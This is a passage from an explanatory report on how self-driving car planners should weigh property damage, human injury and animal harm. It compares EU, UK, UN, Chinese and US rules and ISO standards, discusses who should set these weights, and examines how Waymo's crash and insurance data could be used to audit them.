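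In the barrier case, a fleet would fail to meet the first recommendation if its hard stops raised the injury rate of motorcyclists above the rate with human drivers, however many car occupants it saved. The recommendations don't rank property damage against injury, and none of them deals with animals.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the binding EU rules for giving fully automated vehicles type approval, the official permission to sell a model. It has been in force since September 2022 and was last amended in March 2026. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The regulation's definition of an emergency covers events requiring prompt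 action to limit harm to "human health or property damage", without ranking the two. Under the technical requirements, the system has to adapt its behaviour to safety risks and give the highest priority to protecting human life. Like the German law, this wording does not put a minor injury above property damage.

Comparing autonomous vehicles fairly with human drivers is difficult. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile varies about fivefold by road type alone. They also quote Goodall, who objects to relying on totals because a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may not be acceptable, even though it saves a net 900 lives.

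The regulation's annexes, as adopted in 2022, give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for bringing a system to market. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, compared with about one per 74 million miles on American roads in the figures Koopman and Widen use. If each hard stop in front of a motorcycle had a 2% chance of a collision, and each collision had a 1% chance of killing the rider, one such stop in every 2,000 hours of driving would use up the entire allowance. Such a target limits how often a fleet can take a risk, but it doesn't determine which risks are worth taking, and it leaves out injuries that are not fatal. The annexes also forbid a vehicle from putting the lives of its occupants above those of people outside it.

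Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. The act itself does not rank people, animals and property.

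The word "careful" could matter at the barrier, because a careful driver checks the mirror before braking hard if there is time. A company would therefore find it hard to defend a planner that ignored a motorcycle close behind. But the standard would not settle whether $5,000 of damage was too much to accept to protect the rider.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides how to bring this second regulation into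 national law.

The UN Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The six-month period for objections began on July 30, 2026, when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft.

Both texts rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes the draft Global Technical Regulation's main duties on collisions. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no numerical performance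 requirements.

At the barrier, these duties seem to favour braking, even with a motorcycle behind. A vehicle that drives into a barrier has plainly caused a collision, while many people would say the following driver caused a rear-end crash. If both options count as causing a collision, the vehicle must choose the less severe one, but the quoted wording does not specify whether severity means injury, repair costs or both. It also doesn't cover a choice between a 2% chance of a severe collision and a certain mild one. A proposal in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, would have companies use the frequency and severity of a performance problem to judge whether it poses an unreasonable risk. That is the right calculation, but the proposal does not include a threshold.

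GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that in May, late in the negotiations, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some other experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question until July. The experts also noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

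Further proposals concern the guidance that will accompany the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes one that would treat children and animals as road users who can't be expected to behave predictably, so a safety case would have to cover them. Another, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would name animals and children "under the vehicle carriage" as examples of objects relevant to safety, wording that fits the death of the shop cat KitKat. Either proposal would push companies to detect animals and plan for them, but would leave open how much risk to people a vehicle may take to avoid hitting an animal.

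China has its own binding standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it was published on July 30, 2026, and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within set conditions, including some that still need a person ready to take over. In July 2025, a national ethics committee also issued ethics guidelines for research on driving automation, but these are advisory.

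### American policy, crash reports and recalls

The United States briefly had federal guidance on the ethics of driving software. NHTSA's voluntary *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 named safety, mobility and legality as aims that can conflict. It asked companies to resolve such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. Its example of a conflict within safety was between protecting one car's occupants and protecting another's, and it did not discuss how to weigh injury against property damage.

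The passage had little effect. Law360's *Why We Must Teach Self-Driving Cars How to Crash* (2017) found that the few public commenters who addressed it agreed to leave the subject for later. One carmakers' association said that because morality is subjective, it may be impossible to provide both moral and legal certainty. In September 2017 NHTSA replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, dropping ethics from the topics it asked companies to cover and leaving the subject for further research.

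Nothing has filled the gap at the federal level. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which Sidley describes as expanding NHTSA's authority over automated driving and replacing separate state rules with a federal framework. Sidley also expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. American vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and an argument about "unreasonable risk" is not. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA requested comments on the UN draft covering technical merit, fit with American standards, effects on innovation, and data, but did not ask how a vehicle should weigh damage against injury.

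Crash reporting rules treat property damage and injury differently. The June 2025 version of NHTSA's standing order on crash reports gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. Companies report less serious crashes of autonomous vehicles monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They would therefore have to report hitting the barrier, even though nobody gets hurt.

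This could give a company an unintended reason to brake. A fleet that hit 10,000 barriers would have to report 10,000 crashes, while one that braked for them would report about 200. The second fleet would look much safer by crash count, even though it caused 44 injuries and the first caused none. Regulators and journalists who compare companies by their crash reports should therefore count injuries separately from damage. The threshold also makes the reports a poor record of harm to animals, since killing a cat with little market value would not by itself cause $1,000 of damage.

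American law defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them, so a recall doesn't require a minimum dollar amount of damage or an injury. The definition is broad enough to cover Waymo's software recall after a car hit a utility pole in Phoenix, injuring nobody, and the Cruise and Zoox software recalls over hard braking. The law has no formula for balancing the risk of hitting objects against the risk of braking too hard.

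### How engineering standards define harm

The second edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for failures in electrical and electronic systems, was published in 2018 and defines harm only as physical injury or damage to a person's health. This is narrower than the definition in the general guide that international standards bodies use for safety terms, which also includes damage to property and the environment. ISO 26262 is voluntary, though many manufacturers follow it.

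Engineers using the standard rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries likely to be fatal. An annex suggests that a collision reaches S1 when the chance of any injury is above 10%, and S2 when the chance of a serious or worse injury is above 10%.

Hitting the barrier would rate S0 no matter how much the repairs cost, and the standard requires no special safety measures for S0. Being struck by the car behind would rate S1, because 22% of such collisions injure someone. A collision with the motorcycle would have an 80% chance of injuring the rider and exactly a 10% chance of injuring them seriously, which would put it just short of S2. These ratings help engineers decide how rigorously to develop a braking system. They are too coarse to use as weights, since a bruise and a broken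 wrist can both fall into S1.

ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, so it does not apply to a planner that brakes exactly as designed but with a badly chosen weight. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a sensor that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. A company may include property and animals in that safety case, but the standard does not specify how much weight they should get relative to human injury.

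### The main texts compared

The entries below refer to the duties and passages described above, with their status in December 2026.

| Text | Status | People ranked above property? | Animals mentioned? | Probability addressed? | Number given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Advisory | Yes | Yes, above property if nobody can be hurt | In passing | No |
| German autonomous driving law, 2021 | In force | Human life has top priority; minor injury is unclear | No | No | No |
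| EU expert report, 2020 | Advisory | No | No | Yes, as the distribution of risk | No |
| EU type-approval regulation, 2022 | In force, amended in 2026 | Human life has top priority; minor injury is unclear | No | Yes, as overall risk | One death per 10 million hours, as an indication |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Passed; full system planned for 2027 | No | No | Only by comparison with careful drivers | No |
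| UN Regulation, 2026 | Approved, not yet in force | No | Yes, as something to respond to | Yes, as unreasonable risk | No |
| Ethics passage in US policy, 2016 | Replaced in 2017 | No | No | No | No |
| ISO 26262, 2018 | Voluntary | Counts only harm to people | No | Yes | 10% thresholds for severity |

The U.S. Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, publishes official figures in its guidance on the value of a statistical life (VSL). But no federal rule requires a carmaker to use those figures in a motion planner, or to explain why it chose something else.

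## Who should set the weights and how to audit them

No official values exist for these weights, so whoever programs or trains the planner sets them by default. The driver of the car behind a robotaxi has no say. A weight is legitimate if the people exposed to the risk can see it, can challenge it, and could accept how it was set.

The legitimacy of a weight is separate from its accuracy. A company could privately choose the right value for a broken wrist and still be unable to tell a motorcyclist what entitled it to choose, while a regulator could consult everyone and still settle on a bad value.

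Himmelreich, who described algorithms as policy, turns to political philosophy in *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (2020) because it studies how people who disagree can decide together. Moral philosophy helps one person decide what to do, but reasonable people hold different moral theories and have to share the same roads. Social scientists can find out what most people want, but that doesn't show that the majority may impose it on everyone else. One person may give a cat's life no weight while another would put up with $10,000 of damage to save it. A vote would not prove either of them wrong, but a fair procedure would give the loser a reason to accept the result.

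### Six possible decision-makers

Manufacturers know what their sensors and software can do, and they can correct a bad weight within days. But they also keep any savings from the weights they choose. Menon and Alexander point out in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a manufacturer could end up responsible for nearly all of the risk in minute-by-minute driving without being personally exposed to it, and that self-interest could lead it to choose behaviour that reduces its own liability. Google set a precedent when it acknowledged that its cars broke speed limits and argued that matching the surrounding traffic was safer, as Goodall (2017) noted in *Risk Management*, a lecture to a symposium on ethics. Some research supports Google's argument, but pedestrians beside those roads had no part in the decision.

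Owners could choose the weights as a setting, which would respect their different attitudes to risk. Some already make a similar choice. Goodall cites Audi's adaptive cruise control, which lets the driver pick a following distance of 1 to 3.6 seconds. At 60 mph, that is 88 to 317 feet, and the people in the car ahead have no say in the choice. Owners should be free to accept more damage to their own bumpers, but not to make their ride smoother by putting cyclists at greater risk. Menon and Alexander observe that developers may offer only unaggressive driving styles, which would somewhat reduce the passenger's autonomy. That loss seems small. The question hardly arises for robotaxis, because the company owns them.

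Standards bodies can bring engineers from many companies to a common method. ISO 26262, for example, already contains a judgement about injury in its 10% thresholds for severity. But the people who have time for a standards committee often work for the industry, and the public usually has to buy the finished text to read it. These bodies are better suited to deciding how to measure a fleet's safety than to deciding how much an injury should count. According to Waymo, a checklist of good practice for comparing crash rates is on its way to becoming an international standard.

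A regulator has a stronger claim to set the weights because it answers to an elected government, can invite comments before deciding, and makes decisions that bind every company. The U.S. Department of Transportation has published a value of a statistical life (VSL) for years without causing much alarm. But regulators are slow and open to lobbying, and a new government may reverse what the last one did. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled its VSL for children in 2024 and withdrew the change less than two years later. The reversal shows that an official value can be challenged, but a fleet's treatment of children should not change with each election.

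Courts hear from the injured person and can force a company to disclose its reasoning. In the Anna C case, the judges gave a sensible answer to a question no rule had settled, but only three years after the barge sank. Courts also judge with hindsight, and jurors distrust written trade-offs. Courts are therefore needed to check whoever sets the weights, but are poorly suited to setting the weights themselves.

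The remaining option is to ask the public. Geisslinger averaged 247 people's answers to get the weights for his planner. A citizens' panel involves fewer people but gives them time to hear evidence and argue. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should pay for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. Among other topics, the council considered whether a patient's age should affect the value of treatment, a question similar to whether a planner should give children's injuries more weight. However, a panel's conclusions may depend on who picks its members and the experts who address them.

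### Whether people's stated preferences are stable enough

A survey is a sound basis for policy only if people would give much the same answers on another day and to a slightly different question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested the first condition in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people ten times in two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. Most answers stayed the same, so a survey can detect a strong preference, but it is less reliable for close cases, where the exact weight matters.

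Changing the question can also change the answers, as Tolmeijer and colleagues found with trolley cases. Menon and Alexander cite a British project in which potential customers preferred a car that put its passengers ahead of third parties, whereas Krügel and Uhl's participants steered the car away from the fuller vehicle even when they imagined themselves inside the car. A person may sincerely hold both preferences, since the first study asked about buying a car and the second about steering one. A regulator that used only one of these studies would in effect be choosing whether to consult people as buyers or as drivers.

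Survey answers can rule out weights that nearly everyone rejects, such as zero for a stranger's injury, and help set the ends of a range. They can't justify valuing a moderate injury at $667,400 instead of $500,000. A regulator should set the range after hearing from a citizens' panel that includes motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Companies should then choose weights within that range and explain their choices. Standards bodies can supply the test methods, and anyone who is hurt can still go to court.

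### Separating probabilities from magnitudes

Goodall's lecture proposes a related division of labour, in which engineers and other experts assess risk by calculating probabilities, and elected officials, regulators and juries manage it by deciding the magnitude of each harm. Goodall wants different people to do these jobs, at least in theory, because knowing how often motorcycles hit braking cars does not qualify anyone to decide how much a rider's broken leg should count.

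This is easy to apply to a planner like the one in the Google patent, which lists magnitudes and probabilities in separate columns. A network trained end to end has neither column. If a regulator ordered the company to value a serious injury at $1.49 million, engineers would have no number to change. They would have to alter the training recordings or the rewards until the car's behaviour fitted the order, and those changes might also affect the car's predictions.

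Even when probabilities and magnitudes are listed in separate columns, engineers can offset an official magnitude, deliberately or not, by changing the probabilities. Menon and Alexander note that a more sensitive detector misses fewer objects but makes the vehicle brake for more phantom ones. An engineer who adjusts the sensitivity is therefore deciding how many needless hard stops to accept to avoid one collision, although the job looks purely technical.

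Goodall also warns that cost-benefit analysis suits large, slow decisions and often needs human guidance. A planner makes small decisions in a fraction of a second, so the guidance has to come beforehand. The accountable body could specify behaviour as well as numerical weights. For example, it could require that a car facing $5,000 of damage must not brake hard if a motorcycle behind it is too close to stop. An examiner can check such a requirement in any planner, learned or hand-written. No list of requirements will cover every situation, however, so the company still needs numerical weights to explain what the car does in the rest.

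### From published rates to outside tests

A company should first publish a range of exchange rates, meaning how much property damage its planner will accept to prevent one injury. The range below runs from 40% below the department's injury values to 40% above them, which is the variation the department recommends for testing.

| Worst injury | Damage worth accepting to prevent one | Chance of that injury that equals $5,000 of damage |
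|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 (minor) | $26,000 to $60,000 | 8.4% to 19.6% |
| MAIS 2 (moderate) | $400,000 to $934,000 | 0.54% to 1.25% |
| MAIS 3 (serious) | $895,000 to $2.09 million | 0.24% to 0.56% |

Whoever sets the weights should publish rates for animals in the same way, perhaps for a few groups such as pets, large wild animals and small ones. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether those rates are zero.

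Any departure from official values needs a reason. A company might count an outsider's injury at twice the official value because outsiders gain nothing from the trip, and many people would accept that. Setting a lower value because outsiders seldom win their lawsuits would be much harder to defend. Higher values need reasons too, since they can make the car do a great deal of damage to prevent a few minor injuries.

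The company should next check which choices change as the values vary within the range. With another car behind it, the vehicle should brake at every value in the table. Even if the values are at the top of the range and the chance of a collision is 6% instead of 2%, braking costs only about $2,100. With the motorcycle behind, the vehicle should brake at the low values but hit the barrier at the high ones. The company should report this case as unsettled and state how it breaks the tie. Favouring the rider is reasonable when the costs are this close.

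All of this belongs in the safety case that many regulators will soon require anyway. Menon and Alexander explain how it works. The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. A claim that the car does not endanger riders to save its bumper could rest on three others:

1. The injury values lie within the published range.
2. The car recognises a motorcycle close behind it in rain and at night.
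3. In simulation, it brakes less hard when one is there.

If the second claim failed, a reader would know that the injury values gave the rider little protection. Menon and Alexander also show why the reasons matter under the British requirement to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet this requirement while dividing the risk differently among road users, so meeting it does not explain why the company chose this division.

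Reasonable weights can still produce unacceptable results across a fleet. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to scoring a fleet's safety with a single weighted number, because gains for one group can then offset harm to another. Koopman imagines a country in which autonomous vehicles cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing. The remedy is to require a fleet to meet every one of a set of minimum conditions, including crashing no more than human drivers do and not substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group. These conditions can't replace the weights, which a planner still needs to choose among paths, but they belong in the safety case as limits on the results the weights may produce.

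Outsiders should then test the car in simulated scenes the company has not seen, and check whether the weights implied by its behaviour fall within the published range. Pairs of scenes that differ in one respect are especially informative. If the car brakes harder to save its own bumper than to save a parked car with the same repair bill, it favours its owner. Outsiders should repeat the tests after major software updates, since an update can change the weights unintentionally. Some outside review already happens. Waymo reports that an independent auditor has examined its remote assistance, in which people advise its cars in confusing situations.

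### What fleet data can show

The last step is to compare the car's record on the road with what the weights should produce. Waymo has the best data. According to Waymo's safety hub, its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. An independent IIHS study of about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

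These totals show that the fleet is much safer than average drivers. They are weak evidence of its weights, because a car with excellent reactions can have few crashes and still make the wrong choice between hitting a barrier and hitting a motorcyclist. The proportions of different kinds of harm are more informative.

| Fault in the weights | Property damage | Injuries | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
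| Damage counts for too much | Fewer scrapes and fewer objects hit | More people hurt in rear-end crashes | More hard stops with someone close behind |
| Damage counts for too little | More scrapes and more objects hit | Slightly fewer people hurt in rear-end crashes | Fewer hard stops |
| The type of vehicle behind is ignored | Little change | More motorcyclists hurt | The same rate whether a car or a motorcycle is behind |
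| Animals count for nothing | Hardly any change | Slightly fewer people hurt | No hard stops for small animals, even on empty roads |

Waymo's record has some of the features in the first row. Its vehicles had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected of human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. The 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes is slightly larger than the 42% Waymo reports elsewhere, but it is the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash on the hub. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's.

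The hub does not separate crashes by whether the Waymo hit or was hit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a rough way to do so. It compares federal reports on all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Among rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the driverless vehicle struck another about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck. For human-driven vehicles, the numbers were equal. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide in the same way, its cars struck another vehicle about 10 times and were struck about 78 times. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. On this estimate, Waymo's cars hit the car in front far less often than human drivers do, but are hit from behind almost as often.

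This does not prove that the weights are wrong. A car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind, so we would expect a fleet that brakes normally to be struck at the human rate. The pattern is also old. Goodall noted that Google's cars were struck from behind in 7 of their 12 crashes in the 19 months before February 2016, and that this was not a high rate for suburban streets. Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking was to blame and found none. In rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were standing still at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. But a car struck during a hard stop would still be moving, so these figures don't rule out hard braking.

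Waymo does not appear to have shifted risk onto vulnerable road users overall. Injury crashes are down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, which satisfies Koopman's condition for those groups. The hub lists 8 injury crashes involving motorcycles, too few to tell whether riders close behind a braking Waymo fare worse than other riders.

### Gaps in the crash and insurance data

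Damage-only crashes should show whether a planner gives too little weight to property, but federal reporting rules now make them hard to use. Companies still have to report an injury-free crash below the $1,000 damage threshold if it involved a single vehicle or their own vehicle struck something. They must therefore report a light scrape against a pole but not an equally light bump from behind. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes that this rule made comparison with human drivers impossible, so it stopped publishing one. It had always considered that comparison its least trustworthy because people fail to report many small crashes.

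Towing is also a poor measure of damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The difference arises because companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight.

Injury data have different gaps:

- Federal reports give the worst injury in a crash but not the number of people hurt, so a crash that injures four people counts once. Waymo assumes at least one injured person per crash when it estimates how many injuries it has prevented.
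- Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle. If a Waymo stops hard and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison omits their injuries.
- About half of driverless crashes happen with nobody on board. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above the severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones, but the driverless share rises to 44% when the vehicle has passengers. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by just as much as injuries.
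- Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed the automated vehicle doing the striking, a language model that read only the descriptions recognised this in 7.

Insurance claims look like a natural test, because insurers already separate property damage from bodily injury. Waymo cites research with the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. If Waymo's weights had protected property by putting other people at greater risk of injury, one might expect a smaller reduction in bodily-injury claims than in property-damage claims.

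But these are liability claims, which other people make against Waymo. They leave out damage to Waymo's own cars, so most of the $5,000 at the barrier would be missing. They also leave out most injuries in crashes where the driver behind is blamed. A planner that braked too readily could therefore injure many people without leading to a claim of either kind. An auditor would also need the company's own repair bills and the claims on the other driver's insurance.

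Serious injuries are too rare to help with an audit. The hub's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or worse in 271.3 million miles. Even rear-end crashes that cause injury happen only about once every 3 million miles. If a software update raised that rate by a quarter, Waymo would expect about 84 such crashes instead of 67 after a year at 4 million miles a week. That difference could still be chance, given the uncertainty in the earlier rate. The hub also combines all software versions, so years of older driving would dilute the effect of a recent change.

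Hard stops happen often enough to give an earlier warning. A high rate isn't necessarily bad, since some hard stops save a child's life and others are for a plastic bag. To judge the weights, an auditor needs to know what the car stopped for, whether the object was real, what was behind the car and how close. A planner with sensible weights will brake hard for a barrier less often when a motorcycle is close behind. Waymo publishes no hard-braking rate on its hub.

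Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American association of insurance companies, wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. An auditor could use the same figures to check whether a fleet was saving on repairs by letting other people get hurt.
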